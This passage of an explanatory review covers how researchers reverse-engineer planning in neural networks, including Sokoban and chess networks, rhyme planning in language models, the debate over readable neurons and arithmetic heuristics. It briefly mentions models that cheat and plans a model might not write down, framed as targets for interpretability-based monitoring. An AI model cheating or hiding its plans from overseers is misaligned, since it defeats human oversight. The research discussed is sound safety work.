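Networks of the same design tend to learn the same mechanisms. Four more Sokoban networks learned path channels and extension kernels, and Lin and colleagues found the already known kind of look-ahead in a newer version of Leela.

A small language model can contain a mechanism that becomes reliable only in larger models of the same family. For example, a researcher could use less compute by studying the connections from "accountant" to "an" in Qwen3-4B, which often fails to use them, and then confirm the result in the 14B model. This doesn't always work. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break for its rhymes and Gemma-3-12B does not, so studying the smaller model would not have revealed the larger one's mechanism.

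The general kind of mechanism carries over between model families better than its location does. In all three families in the rhyme studies, steering the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but only some Gemma models also depend on the line break. A researcher making a general claim should therefore test at least two families. It also makes sense to test behaviour first, since checking whether a model chooses "an" correctly takes far less work than drawing a graph.

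### The dispute over plain neurons

Researchers train transcoders because individual neurons seemed unreadable. If neurons are readable, researchers can skip that training. In November 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that small circuits of plain neurons can account for a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features. They trace circuits directly through the neurons using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.

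In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the much broader claim, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that neurons are legible nearly everywhere. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view, for which the best-known evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This looked like superposition, with two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects V shapes, which cats' ears and car bonnets share.

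He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

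In 2023 his project at OpenAI rated only 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. That is still a large increase, but the tools and the standard for saying a neuron has one meaning have also changed.

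IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He thinks that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still mix unrelated things. According to Hindustan Times, he also argues that a sensible label for each neuron doesn't guarantee that researchers have found everything, because a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with another neuron.

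*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher judgements. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

### Measurements since the essay

The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provides some measurements that the essay lacked. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, called experts. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass, prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

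Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a plain-language description of each neuron. Using only that description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

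In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many of a model's strongest neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The share of neurons fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rose because larger models have so many more neurons. The table shows only the dense models, not the mixture-of-experts models.

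| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The group also questions how typical the neurons in the model Goodfire studied are. Experts look selective partly because each receives only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when the tokens were grouped with a standard clustering method instead. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, and it has not tested the 90% figure.

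These counts suggest that individual neurons may get easier to interpret as models grow while whole models get harder, although the counts cover everything a model does on a token, and a circuit for one behaviour needs far fewer neurons. Cammarata agrees that neurons respond to narrower categories in larger models. He trained versions of his image model over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones had a single neuron for cars while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

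In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In Part 2, they found that neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained tools do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on examples.

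Looking at outputs suits the study of planning, because a plan counts only if it affects what the model writes. But a readable label for a neuron does not show that the neuron serves as a plan. The "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found seem to represent the word wherever it comes up, not just in planning. Showing that a neuron serves as a plan takes the same causal tests as showing it for a transcoder feature. Using neurons would let researchers run the tests with less compute, and on models without transcoders, such as Qwen3-32B.

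### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to make the network simpler during training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained small language models while forcing most weights to stay at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything not needed for a given task.

One of their tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, an early layer detects quotation marks and whether each is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, and the model then writes the matching mark. The circuit is small enough for a person to check every connection.

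Sparser weights make a model worse at predicting text, although using a larger model reduces this trade-off. OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. That is about the size of Leela Zero and far below the 4 billion parameters at which Qwen3 begins to plan its choice between "a" and "an". A sparse model small enough to read may therefore be too weak to plan a rhyme. A sparse network for chess or Sokoban looks more feasible, and researchers could compare its algorithm with what they already know about ordinary networks for those games.

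### How much of a network to explain

The dispute about neurons is partly about how ambitious the field should be. In an early paper that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues compared the goal to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would explain existing safety problems and anticipate those of future models.

Cammarata argues that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the part of interest, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a jigsaw puzzle. He also thinks a concept such as deception probably consists of smaller parts that nobody could name before looking. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball writes that success would let developers weaken the parts of a model that lead it to cheat, and monitor its internal computations while people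 use it.

The case against rests mostly on the field's record. The feature maps of 2023 did not hold up on larger models, and Ball cites Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that much of a neural network may be unobservable "dark matter". Nanda's objection would apply even if most labels were right, because a safety guarantee depends on the part researchers have missed.

Partial explanations of a network can mislead. In the chess network Leela, for example, the last layer can override the look-ahead mechanism. But nearly complete explanations exist only for networks with about a million parameters, and even those cover only some inputs. Trying to explain a whole network therefore makes sense at that size. In larger networks, researchers have learned more by choosing one behaviour and following it from input to output, including the parts of the network that work against it.

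### Where to start

The best starting model depends on the question:

- **Can anyone fully explain a learned search?** Start with the public Sokoban network. It is small, a program can check its answers, and 75 of its 96 channels already have labels. How it weighs plans for several boxes against each other is still open.
- **Why does training sometimes fail to produce search?** Train transformers on graphs. They are cheap enough to train dozens of times, and the researcher controls which shortcuts the data allows.
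- **Does a new method for finding plans work?** Try it first on a network whose algorithm is known, such as a compiled one, and then on the Sokoban network, which has the irregular weights of ordinary training.
- **Does a strong player compare lines of play?** Use the chess transformer Leela. The puzzles, probes and important attention heads are already available, and positions with two good moves offer a direct test. Anyone who wants to study a persistent blind spot should choose KataGo instead, because ring positions trigger its mistake reliably.
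- **How does a planned word shape the words before it?** For a span of a few words, use Qwen3 from 4 to 14 billion parameters, because transcoders exist and the prompts are short. For couplets, use Gemma-2-9B, which responds at the line break and needs only about 18 GB for its parameters. Then repeat the experiment on Gemma-3-27B.
- **Does a model's written reasoning determine its move?** Use gpt-oss-20b on mazes. Its weights and its full reasoning text are both public, so researchers can edit either one and compare the effects.
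- **Does a frontier model make plans that it doesn't write down?** Only its developer can test this directly. Outsiders can look for the same behaviour in the largest open-weight model they can run, but would need the developer to check whether the result holds for the closed one.

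## What the recovered algorithms teach about planning and intelligence

A textbook search program has a list of positions to explore, a record of those already explored, a test for whether it has reached the goal, and a rule for where to look next. No researcher has found a list of positions to explore in any of these trained networks. The networks' mechanisms also differ in where they start and what kind of information they pass on.

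| Network | Where the computation starts | What it passes along | How it settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finder on trees | At the goal | Nodes, one edge per layer | Only one way leads up, so it needs no choice |
| Path-finder on graphs | At every node | Sets of reachable nodes | It takes a neighbour whose set contains the goal |
| Sokoban network | At boxes and targets | Planned pushes, about one square at a time | Stronger routes suppress weaker ones |
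| Chess network Leela | Unknown | Information about a later move, sent to the square of an earlier one | Perhaps only in the final scores |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | At the rhyme sound | A candidate last word | Unknown |

### Where the textbook versions stop fitting

Backward chaining is an old method from automated reasoning. The program starts from the statement to be proved, looks for a rule that would yield it, and then tries to prove whatever that rule requires. Brinkmann's path-finding network does almost exactly this on trees for paths of up to five edges. A program would handle a sixth edge by running its loop once more, but the network has no layers left, so it relies on pieces of path that it computed before the goal appeared in its input.

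The Sokoban network resembles bidirectional search, which explores from the start and from the goal until the two explorations meet. Programmers use bidirectional search to examine fewer positions. With three choices at each step, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ ten-step routes from the start, but two five-step explorations cover only $2\times3^5=486$. The network gets no such saving, because its kernels update every square at every tick, however many routes are growing. Growing a route from both ends saves it time instead, since the two halves of a 20-square route meet after about ten applications of a kernel, while growth from one end would take about 20.

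The same network also resembles value iteration, in which a program works out how much reward it can still collect from each square $s$ by repeatedly consulting the neighbours:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\,[\,r(s,a)+V(s')\,].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, and $s'$ is the square it leads to. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 10 and every step subtracts 0.1, the squares one, two and three steps away end up with values of 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value then takes the shortest route. The Sokoban kernels spread values between neighbouring squares in a similar way, and the activations also fade with distance. But the kernels add up contributions, whereas the formula takes the best one, and they contain no penalty for each step, so the strongest route need not be the shortest.

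In Leela, an attention head sends information from a later move to an earlier one, but nobody knows whether that information is a score, the identity of the later move or something else. A conventional chess program passes values from later positions back to earlier ones, and it assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply. The experiments can't show whether Leela looks for that reply, because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the reply was easy to predict.

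Some planning programs work backward from a goal. They find an action that would achieve it, turn that action's requirements into new goals, and repeat until they reach something they can do now. Claude's couplet shows a short piece of such a chain. The planned "rabbit" makes a comparison more likely, and the comparison calls for "like". Lindsey and colleagues did not report a longer chain, or any check by the model that the line could reach its planned ending.

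### Why so many of them work backward

In three of the five networks the computation starts at the end or at both ends, and in Leela information flows from a later move to an earlier one. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of planning, so it doesn't show that good planners work backward in general. Any system that chooses its present move because of a represented future must pass information from that representation to the choice, which is one of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. Finding this flow in Leela is therefore evidence that Leela plans.

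A planner doesn't have to start at the goal. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, works forward from the present position. The tasks probably explain much of why some of the recovered algorithms do start there. In a tree, only one path leads up from the goal to the root, while many lead down from the root. Sokoban's targets are visible from the first move, and a rhyme restricts the last word of a line far more than the first. Chess has no single final position to start from, and nobody has found Leela planning backward from one.

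Reversing the graphs could test this. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis used graphs with several branches from the start and only one way into the goal. If the start had two ways out and the goal had dozens of ways in, most of them dead ends, working forward would take less computation. A small transformer that still started from the goal would have a built-in bias toward working backward, while one that switched direction would be adapting to its task.

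The pattern could also come from what researchers thought to look for. A probe needs a label, such as the square of a later move, so it can only find plans in a form someone has already named. But researchers don't simply find what they expect. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise its rhymes and found that it planned them, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for planned couplets in Qwen3 and found mostly improvisation. Researchers have also found networks that neither plan nor improvise, like the transformer in *Spectral Journey*, which compares distances between lists of numbers.

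### Rules or algorithms

Some researchers doubt that large networks contain many algorithms. They think a network is a large collection of rules that each work in some situations, and that the right answer emerges because enough of the rules point to it. Leela Zero's treatment of ladders fits this description, and David Wu thinks much of KataGo's play does too.

The best evidence comes from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their study went from the whole model down to single neurons:

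1. They patched each attention head and MLP to find a circuit. In the smaller Llama, it accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts.
2. They ranked the neurons in the middle and late layers. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the sums right.
3. They plotted each of these neurons against every pair of numbers. One neuron, for example, is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.
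4. They sorted the neurons into types of rule with an automatic method, which found a type for 91% of them.
5. They removed neurons and measured the damage. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts to which the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Removing the neurons whose rules applied to a particular prompt did far more harm than removing the same number of others.

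Such rules can be enough when combined. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each allows many wrong answers, but only 158 satisfies all three.

The rules also helped explain mistakes. When the smaller Llama got a sum wrong, at least as many rules applied as when it was right, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. Pythia's developers published snapshots from its training, and in these the rules built up gradually and did not replace an earlier method.

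Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a later Llama model, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the models store a number as a position along a straight line and on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles on each circle. For 47 + 38, moving 8 steps from 7 on the circle of ten ends at 5, the last digit of the sum, and the circle of a hundred ends at 85.

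Researchers tested whether a language model represents numbers using circles and a line by replacing its real activations for a number with idealised ones built only from those shapes. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a fit based on powers of the number.

The two accounts are less opposed than they seem. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one stretch of the circle of ten, so one team calls its behaviour a rule and the other could call it a step of the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to describe the inputs of individual neurons in terms of the circles. Under either account, the models are unreliable at addition. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 right.

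Even the best understood addition algorithm in a network works by something like a vote. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarises the case, a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network saw 30% of the possible sums in training and learned to get all the others right. If the numbers wrap round at 113, then 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score that behaves like

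$$\sum_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ runs over a few frequencies. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why it needs several. At $k=1$ the right answer, 13, scores 1 but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. At $k=2$ the peaks are sharper, but answers halfway round the circle also score nearly 1. Only the sum of several frequencies clearly favours 13.

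*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* treats this network as having a kind of understanding, because its answers rest on geometric facts that hold for every pair of numbers. These facts also distinguish the network from an arbitrary set of rules. A single formula covers all the votes, so the network could correctly answer sums it had never seen.

### What would separate the two views

Mistakes on new inputs aren't enough to tell whether a network uses a heuristic or an algorithm. If Wu is right that KataGo misjudges rings because it counts the same liberties several times, it has an algorithm with a bug, even though the mistakes look like a failed heuristic.

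A better test is whether each operation's result becomes the input of the next, in a chain that grows with the length of the problem. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found mostly contribute to the answer in parallel. Each kernel in the Sokoban network is only a local rule about neighbouring squares, but the network applies it repeatedly to its own output, which turns the rule into a search. Brinkmann's path-finder passes the test for up to five edges. Leela passes in part, since it uses the same head for lines of different lengths, but only for certain patterns of captures and sacrifices.

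Researchers could also test whether a network has learned an algorithm or a collection of rules by making the problem bigger. A collection of rules has to grow with the size of the numbers or boards, while an algorithm may need more time or memory but no extra instructions. Researchers could train the same architecture on sums of up to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and count how many neurons each network needs. It would also be good evidence for a recovered method if a program written from it made the same mistakes as the network.

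Arithmetic in these models may also be a poor guide to planning. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the models they studied treat a multi-digit number as a single token, so these models could hardly use the digit-by-digit method that children learn. The team also defined its own types of rule, and a different set might have revealed more structure. Addition also doesn't involve choosing between intermediate positions, whereas solving a Sokoban level reliably requires working some of them out. Networks most likely use rules on their own wherever that is good enough, and chain them together where the task requires it.

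### Human concepts in AlphaZero

People may not be able to learn from a network's knowledge, even after researchers have found it, if it takes a form they don't share. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined how much AlphaZero's knowledge overlaps with that of people. AlphaZero learned chess only from games against itself. The team chose a large set of human concepts, including king safety, material (the total worth of each side's pieces) and threats of checkmate. Many came from the scoring formulas of an old version of Stockfish, and the team programmed 116 others. For each concept, they trained probes on every block of the network at many points during a million steps of training.

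For many concepts, the probes were inaccurate until about training step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Their accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 blocks and then stopped rising.

McGrath and colleagues also approximated AlphaZero's estimate of who will win with a weighted sum of the concepts, which shows roughly what the estimate depended on at each stage of training. At first it depended mainly on material, and by step 128,000 the relative values of the pieces had settled near those taught to beginners. The weights of mobility and king safety rose substantially only after step 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero and described the same order. The version from step 16,000 lost because it made bad exchanges of pieces, and the one from step 32,000 lost because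 it misjudged attacks on the king.

There is more than one way to become very good at chess. Human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied as it trained. Entropy measures this variety in bits, from 0 for a player who always starts the same way to 4.32 for one who picks at random among the 20 legal first moves. It rose from 0.33 in recorded human games before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century, but fell from 4.32 to 2.86 for AlphaZero. AlphaZero's training runs also differed from each other. At one point in a well-known opening, where experts consider two replies equally good, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two other runs gave about the same probability to the other reply.

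The study also found early hints of look-ahead. Among the positions where a probe trained to predict Stockfish's score was furthest off, there were 12 where the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen in an exchange of pieces, so the network may already have taken the capture into account. But probes can't show what AlphaZero uses, and the later blocks remained largely unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper ones.

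### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The later layers are therefore a natural place to look for ideas that people don't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched there and then tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

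To find candidates, they took positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. In each position AlphaZero's tree search supplies a preferred line of play and some worse ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a worse one. The concept is the direction $v$ that solves

$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every } t\le T.$$

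The direction $v$ must be at least as strong all the way along the good line as along the bad one. The optimisation minimises the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, which keeps most of them at zero.

This produced many directions, and most were useless or familiar. Two filters removed those:

- **Teachability.** For each direction, the team collected other positions in which it separated the good line from the bad one. As a student they used the latest version of AlphaZero from earlier in training that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
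- **Novelty.** The team recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in either set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it better. This removed another 27.1%.

As a control, the team also trained student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less.

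The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines behind them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
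|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, unless they calculated it in some unusual way. Of the 13 concepts, eight showed gains and two showed losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With results that varied this much, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 times its standard error, which is still decent evidence that the players did better the second time.

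It is much less certain why they did better. Schut and colleagues report no control group of players. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or they may have learned only that the answers to these puzzles tend to be strange, quiet moves. The researchers raise this possibility, although they think players of this strength are less open to the effect because they look for such moves anyway. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts before taking the same final test, which is roughly the control used for the student networks. With so few players, that comparison would still have been weak. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

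One puzzle gives an idea of what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, inviting Black to chase it away by moving a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. The resulting position is the same except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. Some moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, the black king is exposed and White stands better, but with the pawn still on h7, White would be losing.

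The study passed on ideas of this kind, but nobody has identified the circuit in AlphaZero that computes the direction the puzzle illustrates. The team also found it hard to put into words what a concept's puzzles had in common. They taught with AlphaZero's lines of play, which its search program would produce without any study of the network. Looking inside the network helped them choose and group the positions.

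Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed professional Go players the combinations of stones that most affected KataGo's estimate (*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*). Many of these combinations matched the players' existing beliefs about good shapes, and a few contradicted them. The study did not test whether anyone played better afterwards.

No study since 2025 seems to have recovered a planning method from a network that people didn't already know. Backward chaining, searching from both ends and doubling the distance covered at each step were all in textbooks already. The Sokoban network's way of erasing a blocked route is less familiar, but a standard search solves the same puzzles more reliably. So far, reverse engineering has mostly added knowledge about networks, such as that Leela can find a winning sacrifice and then discard it.

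### Questions about human planning

The recovered algorithms may be more useful as hypotheses about how people plan. In their February 2026 review, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues write that no theory yet describes step by step how people plan in chess. Several of the questions they discuss have counterparts in the networks.

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether chess experts play better mainly because they recognise more patterns or because they search deeper, and studies support both views. They have tried to weaken search without affecting recognition by making players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, which hurt experts more than novices. Researchers can do something similar in Leela, far more precisely, by cutting the single connection that carries information back from a later move.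 Their results suggest that a player can combine recognition and search, since Leela seems to use both in the same tactic.

Experiments show that people drop unpromising branches early when they plan. In one model that fitted people's behaviour, the possible paths compete, each gathering noisy evidence until one reaches a threshold. The Sokoban network's routes compete in much the same way, which shows that this kind of competition, together with a way of erasing blocked routes, is enough to solve hard puzzles.

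People also decide when to think. Chess players spend more time on positions where calculation helps, and stronger players do this more. The Sokoban network seems to do a crude version of this when it walks in circles near the start of a level, where a plan is most useful.

The review also describes planning without step-by-step simulation. In a successor representation, a person or animal stores, for each situation, how often every other situation is likely to follow, and can then decide by looking up these predictions once. The path-finding model that Saparov and colleagues studied builds something similar, but its sets of reachable nodes don't include how likely each node is. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people may combine forward and backward prediction and change direction to suit the task, so they may not share the small networks' bias towards starting at the goal.

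These results are not evidence that people use the same algorithms. The Sokoban network updates a hundred squares in parallel, while people have limited working memory. But each algorithm is precise enough that researchers could fit it to human moves and compare it with existing psychological models.

Maia, a chess network that learned from human games and imitates players of different strengths, might be a better subject than AlphaZero. Researchers could look in Maia for look-ahead connections like Leela's and check whether they matter more when it imitates stronger players. If they did, the search side of the old dispute would gain some support. The evidence would still be indirect, because a network can learn to predict people's moves without choosing them the way people do.
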